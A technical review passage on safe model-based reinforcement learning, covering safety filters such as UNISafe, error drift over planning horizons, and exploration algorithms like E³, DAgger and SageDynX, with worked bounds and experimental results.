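The experiments required a lot of initial data: 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker, equivalent to 8,000 full episodes. Eisele and colleagues collected these data without safety constraints, using a balancing controller for CartPole and a partly trained policy for Walker. They added noise to the actions and replaced every second action with a random one. The results exclude any failures during this stage. The comparison with other methods is still reasonably fair, because those methods received either the same data or the same number of practice steps before their failures were counted. But on a real robot, failures during initial data collection could cause the damage that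 safe learning is supposed to prevent. Eisele and colleagues note that recorded data from any other source could be used instead.

Dyna-SAuR attributes the difference between 30,000 and 4 million steps to the number of actions for which the model must be accurate. The filter permits every action on one side of its boundary, so in many states the model has to be accurate for half of the action space or more. The data must therefore be dense across the six-dimensional action space, but only in a limited region of states, so "local" accuracy for a filter like this can mean local only in the states.

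After the initial phase, the agent learned a walking gait that did not appear in the data, so it generalised beyond its first experience. The confident region changed substantially, but less than on CartPole, and the robot's performance was good from the start and then stagnated. Eisele and colleagues conclude that enlarging the region efficiently in high-dimensional systems remains a limitation, and suggest actively seeking out informative experience as one remedy. The difficulty may be partly due to the amount of new data, since each round adds 40,000 steps, which more than doubles the initial data for CartPole but adds only 1% for Walker.

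### Safety filters that learn from camera images

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested whether treating uncertainty as failure reduces accidents, which Eisele and colleagues did not test. Its method, UNISafe, uses a model that compresses camera images into a latent state, predicts the next latent state and classifies whether that state represents a failure. The model is trained on a fixed collection of recordings, so there are no rounds in which the agent enlarges its safe region.

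An experiment with a simulated car illustrates the problem. The recordings never showed the car entering a forbidden area. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it produced an image of the car in a different, safe place. The predicted state looked normal, so checking whether it was familiar would not have revealed the mistake. UNISafe therefore checks the *transition*, meaning the current latent state together with the action.

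It does so with a separate ensemble that predicts the next latent state. The uncertainty u is the entropy of all the networks' predictions combined, minus the average entropy of each network's own prediction. If the networks agree, u is zero even when they all predict a lot of random noise. Let ℓ(z) be the classifier's safety score for latent state z, which is negative for a known failure. UNISafe replaces this score with

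min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is the permitted uncertainty and κ is a positive scaling factor. The new score is negative if the state is a known failure or if the uncertainty of the transition that led to it exceeds ε. From these scores, the method learns a value for each state that shows whether the best available actions can avoid both. If the task policy proposes an action that leads to a value close to or below zero, a backup policy takes over.

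Seo and colleagues choose ε using recordings held back from training. For each recording, they find an uncertainty level that only a small fraction of its transitions exceed. They then set ε at or above this level for most recordings. With 99 recordings and a permitted error rate of 10%, for example, ε would be the 90th smallest level. For a new recording of the same kind, there is then at least a 90% probability that no more than this small fraction of transitions exceeds ε.

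This guarantee limits false alarms but not how often an unfamiliar transition is classified as familiar, which is the more dangerous mistake. The held-back recordings cannot provide that second limit because they contain no examples labelled as unfamiliar.

A test with the simulated car shows how much the choice of ε matters. Seo and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden area, then compared the filter's outputs with the correct ones.

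| Method | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, calibrated ε | 93% | 95% |
| Ensemble, ε higher by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |
| Ensemble, ε lower by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
| Familiarity of latent state and action | 98% | 87% |
| Familiarity of latent state only | 99% | 56% |

The filter accepted 5% of the unsafe states even with the calibrated threshold, and more than half when the threshold was too high. The last two rows confirm that including the action matters when judging whether a prediction is familiar.

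In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The recordings consisted of 3,000 attempts, both safe and unsafe. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
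| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Model trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Counting unfamiliar transitions as failures reduced the failure rate from 30% to 20%, a difference far too large to be due to the choice of starting positions. According to the paper's text, the main version of UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but the paper's table lists a rate two percentage points lower for the variant with the simpler measure, which does not separate disagreement from noise. That gap is within the range of chance. The clearer difference is that the simpler measure made the filter so cautious that the robot ran out of time in 28% of trials.

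Seo and colleagues also tried UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without knocking it over. They trained the model on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. When they replayed the actions from 50 attempts in which the tower had collapsed, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that considered only known failures.

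A failure rate of 20% is still far from the results on CartPole, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still mispredict a familiar transition, especially in a complex or noisy system. The separate ensemble may also fail to reflect the uncertainty of the model it monitors. Even with good predictions, the learned values are approximations, so the filter may intervene too late or choose a poor backup action.

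## Accuracy needed for long predictions and for good performance

A certificate checks single steps that start from a true state, so the error in one prediction never enters the next. But a planner that predicts many steps ahead feeds each predicted state back into the model to get the following one, so an early error shifts all the later predictions.

### How errors build up along a plan

Let xₕ be the real state after h steps and x̂ₕ the predicted one, both starting from the same measured state. Let f and f̂ be the real and learned dynamics under the plan's policy, let L be a Lipschitz constant of f, and let the model error be at most e at every predicted state. Then

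‖xₕ₊₁ − x̂ₕ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖f(xₕ) − f(x̂ₕ)‖ + ‖f(x̂ₕ) − f̂(x̂ₕ)‖ ≤ L‖xₕ − x̂ₕ‖ + e.

Each step multiplies the existing gap by at most L and adds at most e. After H steps the drift is therefore at most

e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

The table shows this bound for e = 0.01.

| Steps H | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

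If L is below 1, neighbouring states move closer together and the drift never exceeds e/(1 − L), which is 0.1 here. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For a system that multiplies its state by 1.1 at each step, the drift equals the bound if the model is wrong by 0.01 in the same direction every time.

The errors may plausibly be in the same direction, because a fixed model makes the same mistake whenever the plan passes through the same region. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, compute confidence intervals for whole trajectories without assuming that the model's uncertainties are independent.

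L also depends on whether the plan reacts to what happens. With the motor off, two poles that start at rest near the vertical, 0.001 radians apart, are about 0.024 radians apart after one second. A policy that measures the lean and pushes back can shrink this gap, so it may tolerate a much less accurate model than a fixed list of torques can.

### Replanning and a safe set to return to

*Model predictive control* limits the drift by replanning every step or every few steps. Each measurement of the real state resets the drift to zero. But replanning alone does not guarantee safety, because the agent might reach a state from which it can find no new safe plan.

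In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues require every plan to end in a known safe set. If the agent later finds no better plan, it finishes the old one and then follows a policy that keeps it in the safe set. They tested this on an inverted pendulum, where the agent explored the dynamics safely, and on a cart and pole with safety constraints.

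The safe set requires a separate one-step proof. Outside the safe set, the model only has to be accurate enough for one round trip, however long the robot operates. Suppose a robot has 0.1 of clearance along its route, with L = 1.1 and a model error of e = 0.01. The drift bound stays within the clearance for plans of up to 7 steps. Halving the error allows 11 steps, and reducing it to 0.001 allows 25. With L = 0.9 and the original error of 0.01, the bound stays within the clearance for a plan of any length.

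### Safe and useless

An agent with a poor model can always stay in its safe set and achieve nothing. In Luo and Ma's tilting task, the best lean is about 0.41 radians. An agent that knows only that the motor's strength is between 4 and 7 radians per second squared can guarantee that it will hold a lean of about 0.27 radians. Holding that lean is safe but misses much of the reward.

The agent also cannot tell how much more lean a better policy could hold, since a motor of strength 7 could hold 0.49. If measurements narrow the range of possible strengths to 5.9–6.1, the agent can guarantee a lean of 0.404 and knows that no policy can hold more than 0.419. Only the lower end of the range matters for safety, but the agent needs both ends to know that its policy is nearly the best.

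### Known states and expected return

Researchers asked how much of a model an agent needs for good performance long before they asked the same about safety. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) studied systems with a finite number N of states and random transitions. They call a state *known* once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the transition probabilities and the average reward accurately.

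Their algorithm, E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), builds a partial model of only the known states. A single extra state, with no reward and no exit, represents all the other states. Two results make this partial model useful.

The *simulation lemma* applies when every estimated probability and reward is within some α of its true value. If α is of the order of (ε/(NTG))², where G is the largest possible return over T steps, the model predicts the expected T-step return of a policy to within ε. (If Kearns and Singh average rewards over time instead of discounting them, the lemma covers only policies whose average settles within about T steps.)

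The *explore or exploit lemma* shows that the agent can always make progress: either some policy that stays in the known states comes within a chosen amount a of the best T-step return, or some policy reaches an unknown state within T steps with probability above a/G. If the best policy earns more than a of its return on paths that leave the known states, those paths must have a total probability above a/G, because no path has a return above G.

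The agent uses its partial model to compute one policy for exploring and another for collecting reward. It follows the exploring policy if the other policy's return is too low. E³ may therefore stop without modelling some states. In the worst case it models all of them, but the number of steps it needs still grows only polynomially with N, T and 1/ε.

This is an early form of the idea that local accuracy is enough, but its guarantee is about the expected return. The proof of the simulation lemma ignores transitions below some small probability because they contribute little to the average. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step, and the model gives this a probability of zero. Over 100 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the model overstates the average reward by less than 0.1, but the robot falls in almost 10% of runs.

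A designer could give falls a huge penalty so that they affect the average more, but this would widen the range of returns, G. The number of visits needed to make a state known grows with the fourth power of G, so a tenfold increase in G requires at least 10,000 times as many visits. E³ is also unsafe while it learns, because it has to try every action many times in a state before that state counts as known.

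E³ learns about each state separately. Langford and co-authors generalise it to metric-E³, which assumes that distances between states make it possible to build accurate local models. The learning time then depends on how many small neighbourhoods are needed to cover the state space, instead of directly on the number of states. Metric-E³ therefore uses a form of local extrapolation, and its guarantee is again for near-optimal return.

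### Accuracy where the policy goes

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) requires a low average error instead of accuracy at every known state. It also drops the assumption that some model in the chosen class is exactly right. Its error measure compares the predicted and true probability distributions of the next state, and ranges from 0 when they are identical to 2 when they don't overlap.

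Suppose the agent collects data once, fits a model and computes a policy π̂ from it. Compared with any other policy π′, the extra expected cost of π̂ is at most

½(c(π̂) + c(π′)) · γR/(1 − γ)² · (average error),

plus a term for imperfect planning. Here γ is the discount factor, R is the range of costs per step, and c(π) is the largest ratio between how often the policy π visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it.

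With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, total costs range from 0 to 100 and the middle factor is 9,900. If the average error is 0.0001 and both policies visit the same states as the data, the extra cost is at most about 1. If π̂ visits some state-action pair 50 times as often as the data do, the limit rises to about 25. Ross and Bagnell expect such mismatches in practice, because planners tend to choose policies whose costs the model underestimates.

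Their remedy is to collect data in rounds, using a method called DAgger. Half of each round's data comes from running the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's flights. The agent then refits the model to all the data so far and computes a new policy. The bound for the best policy of the sequence no longer contains c(π̂), so the model needs to be accurate on average where the agent's own policies go and where a good policy would go.

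Ross and Bagnell tested DAgger on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. For hovering, training once on data from a fixed exploration distribution worked well with only one of the three distributions tested. DAgger eventually worked with all three, even when the controls acted with a delay that no model in the class could represent.

Like the simulation lemma, this bound limits an expectation, so a policy could crash on rare flights and still satisfy it. The bound also doesn't cover the learning process. In the hovering experiments, Ross and Bagnell ended a training flight whenever the helicopter strayed too far, and noted that someone would have to recover from such an event. With a real helicopter, straying that far could lead to a crash.

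### Exploring without resets

Prajapat and colleagues aim for both guarantees in one continuous run, with no return to a starting state between experiments. Their agent keeps a set of plausible models, made up of all dynamics that lie within its error bounds after every update so far. It uses this set to sort the policies for the next H steps:

- A policy is *pessimistically safe* if it satisfies all constraints and ends in a known safe set under every plausible model.
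- A policy is *optimistically safe* if it does so with a margin ε under at least one plausible model.

The agent runs only pessimistically safe policies, which are safe on the real system if the true dynamics are among the plausible models. The optimistic set contains every policy that is truly safe with margin ε, and others that more data may rule out. Exploration should narrow the difference between the pessimistic and optimistic sets.

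To learn, the agent looks for a policy that is safe under every plausible model and reaches an uncertain state under at least one of them. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the agent can drive the system to the state it wants to measure, but an agent with an inaccurate model may miss that state. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the agent learns something even when it misses. If the system stays close to the planned path, the agent gets a measurement near the uncertain state. If the system strays far from the path, the model must have been uncertain somewhere along the way, and the agent has taken a measurement there.

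The drift bound makes this exact. Let w be the width of the model's confidence interval at a state and action, let L_w be a Lipschitz constant of w under the policy, and let η be the largest possible noise. For a plan of H_c steps, which is H plus some time for moving within the safe set, define

S = 1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H_c − 1).

If w stayed below a threshold ε_c along the whole real path, that path would be within S(ε_c + η) of the planned one. The agent therefore aims for a state where w is at least

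ε_d = ε_c + L_w S(ε_c + η),

which guarantees at least one real measurement with w ≥ ε_c.

The exploration algorithm ends when no pessimistically safe policy can reach a state with w ≥ ε_d under any plausible model. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies its constraints at all times and the algorithm ends after finitely many rounds. By then the agent can recognise as safe every policy that is safe with margin ε and connected to the policies it started with, if necessary after a short move within the safe set. (The condition of connectedness excludes separate safe regions.)

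The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Each component of the dynamics has a norm below a known limit, as in the earlier Gaussian process bound, and the noise is bounded.
- The dynamics, the policies and the interval widths are Lipschitz continuous.
- The agent starts in a known safe set, with a policy that keeps it there under every plausible model. It can steer any plausible model between any two states of the set within a fixed time.
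- The information available from measurements, multiplied by the squared scaling factor of the error bounds, grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The first and third assumptions require substantial knowledge before learning starts.

### The price of a small tolerance

The worst-case number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/ε_c², apart from slowly growing terms. If there is no noise and the policy's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the proof also requires ε to exceed 4Sε_d. For long plans, this requirement makes ε_c far smaller than ε.

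With H_c = 20, L = 1 and L_w = 0.1, S is 57.3, and the agent needs an ε_c of about 0.000065 to guarantee a tolerance of ε = 0.1. If the system contracts instead, with L = 0.8, S is 8.8 and an ε_c of about 0.0015 is enough. The limit on the number of rounds is more than 500 times higher with L = 1, again ignoring the slowly growing terms. Noise also keeps ε above a minimum, however much data the agent collects.

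These figures come from worst-case inequalities, so a real agent may need far less data. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds grow exponentially with the horizon when L exceeds 1. They contrast this with earlier work on learning without constraints, whose bounds grow only polynomially under different assumptions.

### Stopping before the model is accurate everywhere

An agent with a task to do should not have to learn all the dynamics it can safely reach. For this case, Prajapat and colleagues propose an algorithm called SageDynX, which compares two numbers:

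- Jᵒ is the highest reward over H steps that any optimistically safe policy could earn under any plausible model.
- Jᵖ is the highest reward the agent can guarantee with a pessimistically safe policy. To compute it, the agent takes the reward under the mean model and subtracts the most that drift could cost.

The best truly safe policy with margin ε cannot earn more than Jᵒ, and the agent's own policy earns at least Jᵖ. SageDynX therefore stops exploring once

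Jᵖ ≥ Jᵒ − Kε,

where K is a constant. In the tilting task, the agent could stop when it can guarantee a lean of 0.404 and rule out anything above 0.419. It would not matter if the model were still vague about a fast-moving pole, provided no plausible model offered more reward there.

Until the rule is satisfied, the agent searches for pessimistically safe policies that lead to uncertain states and also help with the task, for example by staying close to the optimistic trajectory. As soon as it has an informative measurement, it updates the model and replans from its current state. It can always return safely to the safe set but rarely has to.

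Theorem 2 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays safe throughout, SageDynX stops within the same number of rounds as the full exploration algorithm, and the final policy's reward is within Kε of that of the best connected safe policy. The theorem also assumes that the model is already accurate to within ε_c for every action throughout the safe set. The reward guarantee covers only H steps, while the safety guarantee has no time limit.

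(The appendix sets the permitted gap at 3L_r ε_d times a sum of drift factors, where L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the reward. The proof that the algorithm stops arrives at a somewhat larger gap, so the constant probably has to be larger too. This would weaken the guarantee on reward slightly but would not affect safety.)

According to Prajapat and colleagues, it is enough for the model to be accurate around the optimistically planned trajectory. If w is below ε_d along that whole trajectory, the agent can follow it and earn close to the best possible reward. But new data may show that the trajectory is worse than it looked, and the next most promising one may lie elsewhere. In the worst case, the agent has to rule out one promising trajectory after another until its model is accurate everywhere it can safely go, though the model never needs to be accurate in states that no safe policy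 reaches.

### A lower limit on the data

Prajapat and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs a minimum amount of data to guarantee near-optimal reward. They consider a special case in which the next state depends only on the action, and the reward is the state itself. Finding the best policy then means finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy measurements, a problem with known lower bounds on the data needed.

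For a system with n state variables and the smooth kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²), the number of measurements must grow at least like (1/ε²)(log 1/ε)^(n/2). SageDynX needs about (1/ε²)(log 1/ε)^(2n), which differs from this lower limit only in the power of the logarithm. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the lower limit grows like (1/ε)^(2 + n/ν), where ν measures smoothness. With n = 4 and ν = 2.5, halving ε requires about 12 times as much data. SageDynX is further from the limit for these kernels. These limits apply to the data needed for good performance, not for safety.

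### Racing and drone flight

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone and a simulated racing car. The drone, which had six state variables, had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances. The car, which had four state variables, had to follow a reference path without leaving the track. The researchers ran each task with ten random seeds and compared SageDynX with an agent that used only its initial data and another that explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before pursuing the task.

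The researchers measured regret, the total difference in position from an agent that knew the dynamics exactly. SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of the other agents on both tasks. Its regret rose at first while it gathered data, and then it flew or drove almost like the fully informed agent. The agent without learning never tracked the path accurately. The two-stage agent improved after its exploration phase but had already accumulated a lot of regret, so how far it trailed SageDynX depends partly on how long the researchers made it explore.

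Computing one sequence of controls for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor with a graphics card, which is fast enough for real-time use. To reach this speed, the implementation checks each plan against a finite number of models drawn from the Gaussian process, whereas the theorems require the plan to work for every plausible model. Prajapat and colleagues cite earlier work showing that enough samples, with a suitable tolerance, reliably cover the states the system could reach.
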